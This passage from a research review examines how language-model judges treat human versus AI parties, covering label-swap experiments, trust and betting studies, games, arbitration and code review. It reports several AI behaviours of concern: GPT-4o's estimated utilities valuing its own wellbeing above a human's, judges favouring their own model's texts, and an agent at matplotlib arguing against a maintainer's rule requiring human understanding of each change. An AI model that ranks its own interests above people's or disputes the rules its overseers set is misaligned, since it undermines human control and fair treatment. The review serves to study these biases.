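| Human-written | AI labels score below "Sergey" and the neutral filename | **−0.09** | +0.12 | **−0.20** |
| Human-written | The judge's own brand scores above rival AI brands | −0.04 | −0.10 | **+0.05** |
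| Human-written | Rival AI brands score below the neutral filename | **−0.02** | +0.28 | **−0.18** |
| Human-written | "Chen" scores below "Sergey" and the neutral filename | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Model-written | With a neutral filename, a judge favors its own brand's texts | **+0.34** | −0.28 | **+0.55** |
| Model-written | On its own brand's texts, a judge favors its own label over rivals' | **+0.02** | +0.02 (not significant) | **+0.16** |
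| Model-written | AI labels score below human names | **−0.11** | **−0.12** | **−0.13** |

Only the last prediction held for all three models. The penalty for an AI label was similar across them, at a little over a tenth of a point.

Claude seems to have favored files with a named author, whether human or AI. Its AI-labeled files scored higher in the first row because the comparison group combined "Sergey" with the neutral filename. The published differences imply that Claude scored AI-labeled and "Sergey" files about equally on average, both about a quarter of a point above files with the neutral filename. By the same calculation, GPT-6.1 Sol scored AI-labeled files 0.15 points below "Sergey" files, and Gemini scored them 0.25 points below.

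Popov's second experiment allows a rough comparison of text and label effects on the same scale. With a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol's own-model premium was about three times as large as its penalty for an AI label, and Gemini's was about four times as large. If a similar pattern held in disputes, an agent built on the judge's own model could gain more from its prose than it lost from its label. Claude's premium was negative, so if Claude were the judge, both effects would count against such an agent.

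The effect also varied widely between documents, which the averages don't show. A rival AI's name raised Claude's score for Popov's article about junior chess by 0.77 points but lowered its score for his teaching assignment by 0.11. In a small check with one text, the effect also depended on how Claude received the document. Naming Claude in the filename raised the score Claude gave by 0.69 points in the original setup, made almost no difference when another Claude model passed on the text, and lowered the score by 0.28 when Claude opened an uploaded file. A project that tested its judge in one setup could therefore get a different bias after connecting it to other software.

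The recent paper *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in prose, Chae and colleagues had models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then had the judges rate these selections on a seven-point scale. They labeled each selection as either "your own selection" or "another language model", whether or not that was true.

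Eight of the ten judges scored the same text 0.2 to 0.5 points lower on average when it was labeled "another language model" than when it had no label. GPT-5.5 was one of the eight, scoring it 0.34 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.7's scores hardly changed. The label "your own selection" raised the scores of eight judges. A case file might therefore hurt an agent by calling it another language model, or help it by saying it runs on the same model as the judge. However, the experiment had no human label, so the penalty may apply to any author other than the judge and not to AIs in particular.

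In a repeat of the experiment with research proposals, the judges gave proposals labeled as their own higher scores for novelty and excitement but lower scores for feasibility. This suggests that these labels do more than raise or lower all of a judge's scores together.

### Why a small penalty can decide a close contest

The results range from a 34-point shift to a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale partly because the experiments measured the effect differently. Haverals and Martin had judges choose between two passages with opposite labels, while the other experiments had them score one text at a time. A small change in score can decide many choices if the texts are close in quality.

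When GPT-6.1 Sol scored the same human-written file repeatedly, about 95% of its scores fell within 0.3 points of the average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15. Suppose two texts are equally good, the one labeled as AI-written scores 0.11 points lower on average because of its label, and the higher score wins. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the text labeled as human-written wins about 70% of the time. Swapping the labels would therefore change each text's chance of winning by about 40 percentage points.

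If one text were half a point better, it would win about 97% of the time with the AI label and almost always with the human one, so the labels would change the result in only about 3% of contests. In the Queneau experiment, the labels also had the most influence on close choices. This calculation is only an illustration, because a model that compares two texts may not score them separately first.

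Haverals and Martin's format is more relevant to disputes, because a judge also has to choose between two sides while seeing both labels. But the models they tested are at least a year and a half old, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with models as recent as Popov's. His small average penalties don't show that a current model would be nearly neutral in a close contest.

### Inherited distrust or a clue to quality

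Haverals and Martin argue that models have learned a human prejudice against machine creativity. Training text is often critical of AI-made work, and models are then trained further to give answers people prefer, which may teach them to defer to humans. This would explain why models from so many developers are biased in the same direction as people. It is less clear why the models' bias was two and a half times as large. Preference training might have amplified it, but the experiment did not compare models before and after that training.

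The models may instead have treated "AI" as a clue to quality, perhaps because much of their training text comes from a time when AI-written stories were usually worse than those by a published author. If so, the label should matter less when one passage is clearly better, as it did for the 12 lopsided styles.

Differences between AI brands also fit this explanation. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues found that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Beliefs about each product's quality would produce this difference, but a general distrust of machines wouldn't.

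Other results are harder to explain as a sensible use of evidence. Calling the author "an award-winning AI" should have removed much of the doubt about its ability, but the models chose its passage only 41.0% of the time, compared with 39.6% when the label was just "AI-authored". In the lipogram, a judge able to check for the letter "e" didn't need to know who wrote the passage.

The two explanations overlap, because human distrust of AI work is partly a belief about its quality. The distinction still matters for newer judges, because an outdated belief about quality should fade as models train on more recent text, whereas a dislike of AI authors as such might not. The penalties in Popov's experiment are small but not zero, which is consistent with either explanation.

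### From literary taste to faults

Most of these experiments asked for judgments of taste or opinion, but many disputes are about whether someone made a mistake. The closest evidence comes from Nahar and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same comments, labels and rating scales that their human participants had used. The models rated fallacious comments lower than sound ones, and this gap didn't depend on the label. No two labels produced significantly different ratings of the comments' logic. Results were similar when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or to act as expert evaluators, and when they tested two smaller open-weight models.

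A judge that ignores labels can still be bad at finding faults. GPT-5.2 rated sound comments 0.70 points higher than fallacious ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them 0.66 points higher, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 1.24 points higher. These gaps were smaller than the gap of about 1.4 points for people who saw no label, but larger than the gap of about 0.5 for people misled by a label into thinking a human had written the comments. The gaps are only a rough guide to skill, because some judges use more of the scale than others.

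Labels may affect models' ability to find faults as well as their taste. In the lipogram, where judges had to choose between two passages, the label influenced how they treated a clear fault. The fallacy experiment used newer models than the Queneau experiment and had them rate one comment at a time, and both differences could have reduced the label's effect.

In the hypothetical code dispute, the label should matter more for the duplicated code than for the dates before 1970, because a test can settle the question about dates. For the duplicated code, these experiments suggest that the label "AI" would hurt the agent more often than help it. But the labels in the experiments showed only who wrote each text. A judge in a real dispute would also know that one side is a volunteer responsible for the library and that the other is a contributor appealing her decision, and either role could affect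 the verdict more than the words "human" and "AI".

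## Trust ratings and bets on humans versus algorithms

A judge often has to decide whose account to rely on, which differs from rating writing. In the hypothetical code dispute, the agent and the maintainer disagree about old dates, and the judge may know how often each has been right before. Psychologists have long studied how people choose between human and algorithmic advice, and researchers have adapted several of their experiments for language models.

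### Algorithm aversion in people

Algorithm aversion means trusting an algorithm less, relative to a human, than its record warrants. The opposite error is called algorithm appreciation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated algorithm aversion in 2015 by having people bet on predictions from a human or an algorithm. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it was the better predictor. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) asked people how much they would trust a human or an algorithm with various tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. People trusted the human more on 77% of the tasks.

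In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave language models versions of both experiments. They collected their main results in mid-2024 from eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the GPT, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 families. In January 2026 they repeated both experiments with six newer models and got quite different results.

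### Ratings of trust

In the rating experiment, the prompt listed 27 tasks and named a suitable human expert for each, such as a pilot for flying a plane. The model rated its trust in the expert and in "an algorithm" from 1 to 100, with no information about how well either performed. Each model rated every task 100 times.

All eight 2024 models gave the humans higher trust ratings than the algorithms. The average gap ranged from 5.1 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.7 for one of the Llama 3 models. Five models rated the human significantly higher on every task, so they were more consistently averse to algorithms than people were. The gap averaged 21.2 points for the smaller models and 15.7 for the larger ones.

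The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the human was an expert and the algorithm was unspecified. When Bo and colleagues changed "algorithm" to "expert algorithm", the gap shrank, but every model still favored the human. When they changed it to "LLM agent", the gap grew. That wording is the closest to a dispute with an AI agent, and the result suggests that models from 2024 would have started with some distrust of the agent.

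### One bet, step by step

The betting experiment used six tasks, including predicting heart disease, students' grades and whether offenders would reoffend. In each trial, the model saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on which one would get the next prediction right.

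The paper prints one heart disease trial, in which 1 means disease and 0 means no disease:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cardiologist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm was right about nine patients and the cardiologist about six. (An accuracy of 50% would give five, so the researchers may have set the chance of each prediction being right instead of the exact number of right predictions.) The two agreed on five patients and were right about all of them. On the other five, the algorithm was right four times and the cardiologist once.

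Suppose a judge starts out considering every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely for each predictor. After seeing this table, it should be about 93% confident that the algorithm is more accurate. If the two names were swapped, it should be equally confident that the cardiologist is more accurate, so a fair judge would switch its bet.

The human and the algorithm were each the stronger predictor in half of the trials, so a judge that always followed their records would have bet on each equally often. The 2024 models bet on the algorithm in 69.9% of the student trials and 69.6% of the reoffending trials. Their preference for the algorithm was weakest in the heart disease trials, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, and expressed no preference in the rest. Llama 3 8B bet on the algorithm in every reoffending trial, regardless of the records.

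In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly better at spotting the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the human. The opposite was true in three. The main exceptions were GPT-4 Turbo, which usually bet correctly whichever predictor was stronger, and Llama 3.1 8B, which bet roughly at random.

### The control with two algorithms

The lean might have come from something else in the prompt, such as the layout of the records. To check, Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with both predictors described as algorithms. They were named "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B" in the reoffending task, and given the random codes "g31XK" and "ELeyT" in the student task. These names give no reason to prefer either predictor, so the bets should split evenly if nothing else in the prompt caused the lean.

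Models chose Algorithm A 50% of the time. In the student task, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored ELeyT, which the researchers attributed to chance. The other models chose ELeyT 52% of the time. The models' preference therefore seems to depend on one predictor being human and the other an algorithm.

The control can't show whether the models overrated algorithms or underrated human experts. It also doesn't rule out that the models favored the algorithm to please the user who built it. In the printed heart disease prompt, the user begins by saying that "we" built the algorithm and asked a cardiologist for predictions. Both predictors in the control were algorithms, so this wording couldn't favor either one, and the results would look the same whether or not it mattered when one predictor was human.

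### The January 2026 rerun

For the rerun, Bo and colleagues used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. The average gap in trust was now close to zero. Only GPT-5 showed a statistically significant gap, rating the algorithm as more trustworthy (p = 0.04).

All six models nevertheless rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. The average can be near zero despite this if the models favored algorithms by small margins on many tasks and humans by larger margins on fewer tasks. They still tended to favor humans on subjective tasks.

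To compare the bets, the researchers fitted the same logistic regression to the old and new results. It estimates the log-odds that a model bets on the stronger predictor. For a smaller 2024 model, the log-odds were −0.78 when the human was the stronger predictor, a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.78), or 31%. When the algorithm was stronger, the log-odds were 2.04 higher, at 1.26, a probability of 78%. The table shows the probabilities that the published coefficients imply for a typical task.

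| Models | Correct bet when the human is stronger | Correct bet when the algorithm is stronger | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% | 47 |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% | 29 |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% | 5 |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% | 3 |

The newer models almost always bet on whichever had the better record, the human or the algorithm. They still leaned toward the algorithm, but this lean was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

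Much of the bias remained when measured in odds. The coefficient for a stronger algorithm fell from 2.04 to 1.46, so the odds of a correct bet were still about 4.3 times as high when the algorithm was stronger, compared with 7.7 times in 2024. The difference looks small in percentage points because the newer models rarely made mistakes, whether the algorithm or the human was stronger. With one predictor at 90% and the other at 50%, the test had become too easy to reveal much bias. Records of 70% and 60% would make bias easier to detect, and would be more like a dispute in which both sides have a reasonable case.

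Both versions are also limited as evidence about disputes because the bets were on "an algorithm" rather than an LLM agent. In the 2024 ratings, models trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain algorithm, so they might also have been less willing to bet on the agent.

### How quickly these results go out of date

In about a year and a half, the models' stated trust went from clearly favoring humans to neutral or slightly favoring algorithms, while the bias in their bets shrank. Every model tested in 2024 sided with the human more often in its ratings than in its bets, and every model tested in 2026 did the reverse. Someone who relied on the paper's main results, reported in its abstract, would be wrong about which way the newer models' ratings lean. The rerun may also be out of date, since all six of its models came out in 2025.

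Bets and ratings probably change for different reasons. Models should choose the right bet on these records more often as their reasoning improves, but trust ratings have no right answer and can drift in either direction as the training text changes. Bo and colleagues suggest that both better reasoning and more favorable public attitudes toward AI may have contributed to the changes. If so, evidence that a model misreads a clear record will probably go out of date quickly, but better reasoning may do less to remove a bias that appears when the evidence is thin.

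Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, found another source effect that seems weaker in newer models. They asked models yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, then told each model that another AI assistant disagreed with its answer and gave that assistant's argument. Describing the assistant as a specialist in the field, while keeping the argument the same, raised the share of reversed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points.

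Chen's point-splitting task showed that newer models aren't always less biased, so a bias measured in one judge model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it.

### How much weight a human prediction gets

A bet forces the model to choose one side, so it may not show how much the model relied on the other. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) measured reliance on a continuous scale. They gave GPT-4 two numerical predictions, each labeled as coming from a human, a machine-learning model or an unknown source. GPT-4 also saw how both sources had done in the previous round, then made its own prediction. The researchers ran 200 rounds for each combination of labels and order.

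They calculated the weight that GPT-4 gave to source i from how close its final prediction was to each source's:

weight of i = |prediction of j − final| / (|prediction of i − final| + |prediction of j − final|)

Here j is the other source. If the human predicts 40, the machine-learning model predicts 60 and GPT-4's final answer is 55, the human's weight is 5/(15 + 5), or 25%, and the machine-learning model's is 75%.

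The "human" label reduced a source's weight, compared with that of an unknown source, by 1.5 points out of 100 when both sources had made large errors and by 1.2 points when both had made small errors. The machine-learning label made no significant difference in either case. When one source was less accurate than the other, the "human" label reduced the weight by 1.6 points if the less accurate source came first and by 2.5 points if it came second. These effects are small, given that the weights in individual rounds typically differed from the regression's estimates by 16 to 21 points.

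The averages probably understate the label's effect when a human and a machine-learning model competed directly. The two weights in a round always add up to 100, so when both sources were labeled "human", the label couldn't lower both weights. If the study had equal numbers of each kind of round, its high-error results imply a still slight lean toward the machine in mixed rounds, with weights of roughly 48 for the human and 52 for the machine.

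Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 punished human errors more severely than algorithmic ones, but their figures don't support this. In the high-error data, each additional unit of error lowered the weight GPT-4 gave a source by nearly the same amount, 0.289 points for a human and 0.301 for a machine-learning source. GPT-4 gave the human less weight whether or not the human had just made a large error.

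The researchers also asked GPT-4 how much it trusted each source. In the high-error rounds, these trust scores didn't differ significantly between the labels, even though the weights did. As in the 2024 experiments by Bo and colleagues, the model's stated trust was a poor guide to which source it relied on.

### When a human and a model give opposite answers

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, ran an experiment closer to a dispute. They gave four models yes-or-no questions along with two opposing answers, one from a human and one from "an LLM". The human was either a domain expert or a friend of the user. There were 300 questions each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. Every question appeared once with the human right and once with the LLM right, so neither source was more reliable overall.

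The researchers then looked at the cases in which a model's answer differed from the one it gave without hearing any opinions. The table shows how often it moved toward the human's opinion.

| Questions | Toward a human expert | Toward a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 91% | 40% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgment | 81% | 28% |

Models usually kept their original answer. When they changed it, they sided with a human expert far more often than with the LLM, but they sided with the LLM more often than with a friend. On the reading questions, they changed 7.1% of their answers when the human was an expert, which works out to about 6.5% toward the expert and 0.6% toward the LLM. When the human was a friend, they changed 4.1%, or about 1.6% toward the friend and 2.5% toward the LLM.

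How the human was described therefore mattered more than that they were human. In the code dispute, a judge might defer to someone described as the library's long-time maintainer but discount the same person described as a volunteer. Part of the experts' advantage may also come from the word "expert", since Bajaj and Tiganj never described the LLM as one. Tang and Lin's results suggest that calling the LLM an expert would have helped it.

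### Games against a human or an AI

In economic games, researchers can tell a model that the other player is a human or an AI and see how its play changes. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to return. Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* that most models sent more to humans than to AI agents. Compared with what it sent a player of unstated identity, the open-weight model Vicuna-33b sent $0.40 more to a human and $0.84 less to an AI agent. The models are now old, but the result is consistent with the penalties for written work labeled as AI-generated.

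In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In *How does AI distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had models play for stakes from $10 to $10,000. As proposers, the models gave up a large share of the money they could have kept, and an even larger share when the responder was human. This might be generosity, or it might be caution, because people often reject low offers that a purely self-interested player would accept.

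*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which generosity plays no role. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. If everyone guessed randomly, the average would be 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone then guessed 33, the best guess would be about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the best guess if all players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too.

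Kim tested 28 models, each 50 times against each kind of opponent. Of these, 21 guessed clearly lower against AIs (typical median 0) than against humans (typical median 20). Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but a model could do the same just by having learned that computers play more logically than people. A guess of 20 against humans is also sensible, because people usually guess between about 22 and 33, and two-thirds of that is about 15 to 22.

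A model could thus be more generous to humans while expecting AIs to reason better. Wang and colleagues' allocation task measured only how a model shares points, so it couldn't detect that expectation. In a dispute over who is right, the expectation may matter more than the generosity. If the judge expects the agent to have reasoned more carefully than the maintainer, it may side with the agent on a point that neither has proved.

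### Choices between human and AI welfare

Some researchers have asked models to choose between the interests of humans and those of AIs. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models many pairs of hypothetical outcomes and asked which they preferred. They used the choices to estimate how much value, or utility, a model attached to each outcome. A common way to do this, which *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes in a review of later work, gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ that represents how variable the model's valuation is. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

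P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so if two outcomes have equal averages, the model chooses each one 50% of the time. If the averages differ by one unit and both spreads are 1, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average about 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues used such utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o's exchange rates put the model's own wellbeing above that of an average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

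Two later papers give reasons to doubt that such rankings would carry over to a judge's decisions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested 50 outcomes in five deployment contexts and argues that the context changes a model's preferences. The outcomes included ones about human lives, AI agency and self-preservation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the utilities estimated from models' choices and how the models behave.

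GPT-4o also made the opposite choice when asked more directly. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented 12 models with variations of the trolley problem, the dilemma about sacrificing one life to save others. In one version, an android had to decide whether to sacrifice another android to save a human. GPT-4o chose to sacrifice the android in all 118 runs, and every other model did so at least 94% of the time.

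The models were much less consistent when the android had to kill another android to obtain information needed for human safety. Seven of the 12 refused in most runs, and GPT-4o agreed in only 22.9%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't follow a fixed principle of putting humans first. But the models were probably reluctant because they objected to killing for the information. In a third version, they had to choose between an android and information that could save a human, and all 12 chose the information in most runs. The experiment had no version in which the android had to kill a human for the same information, so it can't show how much of the reluctance was specific to androids.

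## Models used in arbitration, code review, peer review and moderation

People have started to use language models in real disputes. The American Arbitration Association has announced an AI arbitrator, according to a newsletter from its AAA-ICDR Institute, and researchers have tried models on consumer claims, contested bets, code and research papers. This work is closer to a dispute between a human and an AI agent than trust games or trolley problems are, but little of it was designed to measure bias toward a party. Some researchers varied a party's identity, which can isolate its effect. Others only observed the parties' identities or left identity out of the design.

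### Consumer claims and contested bets

Kleros is an online platform that settles disputes with randomly selected, crowdsourced jurors. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends it some of its customers' claims about unauthorized withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Kleros's founder, Federico Ast, and two colleagues gave 99 of these claims to language models, along with the decision rules the jurors had used. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports the results. Ast and his colleagues have a stake in how models compare with human jurors, since Kleros's service uses them.

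ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three of the 99 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Claude's total was closer to the jurors', but the article doesn't give the jurors' total or either model's rate of agreement with them on individual cases. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement. If the jurors had also ruled for 14 consumers, but a different 14, Claude would have disagreed with them in 28 cases, while a model that always ruled for Lemon would have disagreed in only 14.

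Both of these models ruled for the company in most cases, although Ast and his colleagues write that different models can have opposite leanings. Judging by the two models' totals, they must have agreed on between 82 and 88 of the 99 claims. Two versions of Claude differed about as much. Opus 4.8 made the same decision as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases, and ten of the 11 changes were from the consumer to Lemon, so consumers won only five cases under Opus 4.8.

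Opus 4.8 seems to have applied a stricter burden of proof than Opus 4.7. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorized it. Opus 4.7 judged this a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defense weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so.

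In every case in the test, a consumer brought a claim against a company, so a preference for companies would look the same as a strict burden of proof. The same problem could arise with AI agents. In the hypothetical code dispute, a strict burden of proof would hurt the agent because the agent is the one appealing. But if a company used an agent to decide refunds and customers challenged its decisions, the same rule would hurt the customers, and the agent would win most of the disputes even if the judge ignored who was human.

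*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested models on contested bets from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events. When users disagree about an outcome, often because the wording is ambiguous or news reports conflict, a system called UMA settles the dispute by vote. Without knowing the vote, DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final outcome in 89.58% of disputes, and Qwen Max did so in 89.19%.

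These figures suggest that models can settle many factual disputes the way people do. They don't show whether the models would be impartial between a human and an AI, because the disputes were about events rather than the parties' conduct, and the researchers did not vary who the parties were. Agreement with human voters would also be poor evidence of impartiality if the voters were biased.

### Conflicts in which a party's gender changes

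Research on gender provides better evidence that a model's view of a conflict can depend on who the parties are. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which one person clearly behaves badly. Language models first wrote each conflict with placeholders for the aggressor and the victim, and other models checked the drafts for hints of gender. The drafts were then turned into first-person posts in which the aggressor asks for advice. The researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" as the last step. In one post, the narrator runs a small urban beekeeping project with a partner and has diverted money meant for the bees' winter sugar.

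Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, responded to both versions of every post, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the responses. In conflicts between couples, the models put full blame on male narrators an average of 23 percentage points more often than on female narrators. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 90.2% for men and 67.9% for women. In conflicts at work or in public, the gap averaged six points. The gaps also tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious, which fits the label experiments, where labels mattered least in clear cases.

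A model scored the responses, but the scores seem fairly reliable. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the scorer, the gender gap was in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Si and colleagues also tested Qwen models with and without reasoning before answering, and reasoning didn't reliably reduce the gap.

The larger gap for couples may come partly from the design, because changing the narrator from a woman to a man also changed the partner from a boyfriend to a girlfriend. The models may have been harsher because a man did the harm, because a woman suffered it, or both. In the public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changed. The models were also advising someone who had plainly done wrong, which is easier than choosing between two parties who each have a case.

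Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the poster's and the other party's genders. Four models then decided whether the poster was to blame.

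The table compares versions of the same post that differ in one party's gender. The last two columns show how much making that party a woman changed the odds of blaming the poster.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Changes that favored women | Net shift toward women, in points | Odds of blame, female poster | Odds of blame, female other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
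| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

The models were somewhat less likely to blame a woman and much more likely to blame someone whose conduct affected a woman. In one case, the poster had refused to move near a partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the extra rent and debt. When the poster was a man, three of the four models cleared him if the partner was a boyfriend but blamed him if the partner was a girlfriend.

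The large changes in odds and the small net shifts are compatible because most posts were clear-cut. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise GPT-5 mini's chance of blaming the poster from 50% to about 90%, but would raise a 0.1% chance only to about 0.9%. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues kept only posts on which at least 70% of the forum's users agreed, so the net shifts might be larger in more evenly balanced disputes.

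Some of the verdict changes were random. When the researchers ran a sample of posts five times, the models gave their most common verdict 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The net shift is therefore a better measure of the bias than the number of changes. Qwen changed almost one verdict in five, but more than a third of those changes went against women.

The gender studies show that models willing to rule on a conflict don't always ignore facts about the parties that shouldn't matter. This suggests that in disputes with AI agents, a judge may react to either party's identity, and more strongly to that of the party whose conduct isn't in question. For example, a judge could be neutral about agents in general and still treat an agent's conduct as worse because it affected a human volunteer. The gender studies can't show whether models do this, since "human" and "AI" have different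 associations from "man" and "woman".

### A real dispute over agent-written code

Whether a contributor is a human or an AI can be part of the dispute, as it was at matplotlib in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh was enforcing a rule that a human must understand each change, while the agent argued that only the code should matter.

The episode illustrates a problem with measuring bias by swapping labels, though it can't show how a judge model would rule. Under matplotlib's rule, a judge should reject the pull request if the author is an agent acting alone, but might accept the same code from a human who could explain it. Changing the label would then change the verdict because the rule makes authorship relevant. A judge that accepted the code under both labels would seem unbiased while ignoring the project's policy.

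The hypothetical date function doesn't raise this problem, because that maintainer objected to duplicated code and possible errors, not to the author. In a real project, a maintainer could raise both kinds of objection in the same rejection.

### What sways a judge of code

Notes about code can sway judge models even when the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave two small Qwen models and a GPT model pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one answer better than the other. They added short notes about where the answers came from or what they were like, and showed each pair in both orders.

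One set of notes attributed the first answer to the judge's own model family and the second to a different system. Another attributed the first to a well-known model and the second to an anonymous system. Other notes claimed that an answer followed an expert handbook, that developers preferred its style, or that it was a refined revision. Several of these notes made the judges more likely to choose the answer the notes favored, so accuracy rose when that answer was the better one and fell when it wasn't.

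Even irrelevant details could lower accuracy. On test-writing tasks, the GPT model chose the better answer 77.46% of the time without notes, but 62.51% of the time when notes described one answer as having rich formatting and engaging trivia and the other as plain.

Zhao and colleagues varied the author's identity only between AI systems. No note named a human author, and the prompt described both answers as the work of AI assistants, so the results don't show whether a judge would favor a human or an agent. They suggest that code review can be subject to the effects seen with essays and stories, even though code is easier to check. The agent in the hypothetical dispute could also benefit from such cues without any label, by citing a style guide in its appeal or sounding more confident than the maintainer.

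*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measured bias by having models judge whether human-written and model-written programs were correct, then comparing the number they approved with the number that passed tests. This accounts for the possibility that one group's programs are better, which comparing approval rates alone does not. But errors can still cancel out. If five of ten programs pass the tests and the judge approves the other five, the totals match even though every verdict is wrong.

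*Bias in the Loop* reports in its summary that large commercial models such as GPT-4 Turbo were the most reliable judges in the study, while smaller models often approved incorrect code. A judge with that weakness would favor whichever group submitted more faulty code, even if authorship had no effect on its decisions.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb studied four AI products that both write and review code on GitHub. Three of them left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request, on average, when the same product had written the code. This doesn't look like leniency, but the typical difference was small, and a minority of pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the increase in the average. More comments could also mean that the code had more faults.

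The same difficulty arises when the reviewer stays constant. CodeRabbit, which reviews code but doesn't write it, suggested restructuring the code more often in its comments on Claude Code's pull requests (35.0%) than on Copilot's (10.5%). That could reflect a difference in the code, in how developers use the two tools, or in how CodeRabbit treats each tool's work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb only observed who had written what, so their data can't separate these explanations.

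### Why acceptance rates can't reveal bias

Projects accept agents' code less often than humans'. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies that found this gap. Li and colleagues found it within the same popular repositories, and Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human-written ones from the same developers. Projects accepted older bots' code even less often. In a 2021 study by Wyrich and colleagues, maintainers merged 37% of bots' pull requests, compared with 73% of humans'.

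People made many of the decisions behind these gaps, so the rates are weak evidence of how a judge model would rule. They aren't clear evidence of human bias against AI either.

Acceptance rates differ greatly between agents, so whether reviewers appear to favor agents over humans can depend on which agents are in the sample. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) collected 11,048 closed pull requests by agents and found that projects had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. In another sample, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found an average acceptance rate of 83% for OpenAI's Codex but only 45% for Copilot. If Codex wrote 80% of the agents' pull requests and Copilot the rest, the agents' overall rate would be about 75%. With the shares reversed, it would be about 53%. If the human rate were 65%, reviewers would appear to favor agents in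 the first case and disfavor them in the second, even though they accepted each agent's pull requests at the same rate in both.

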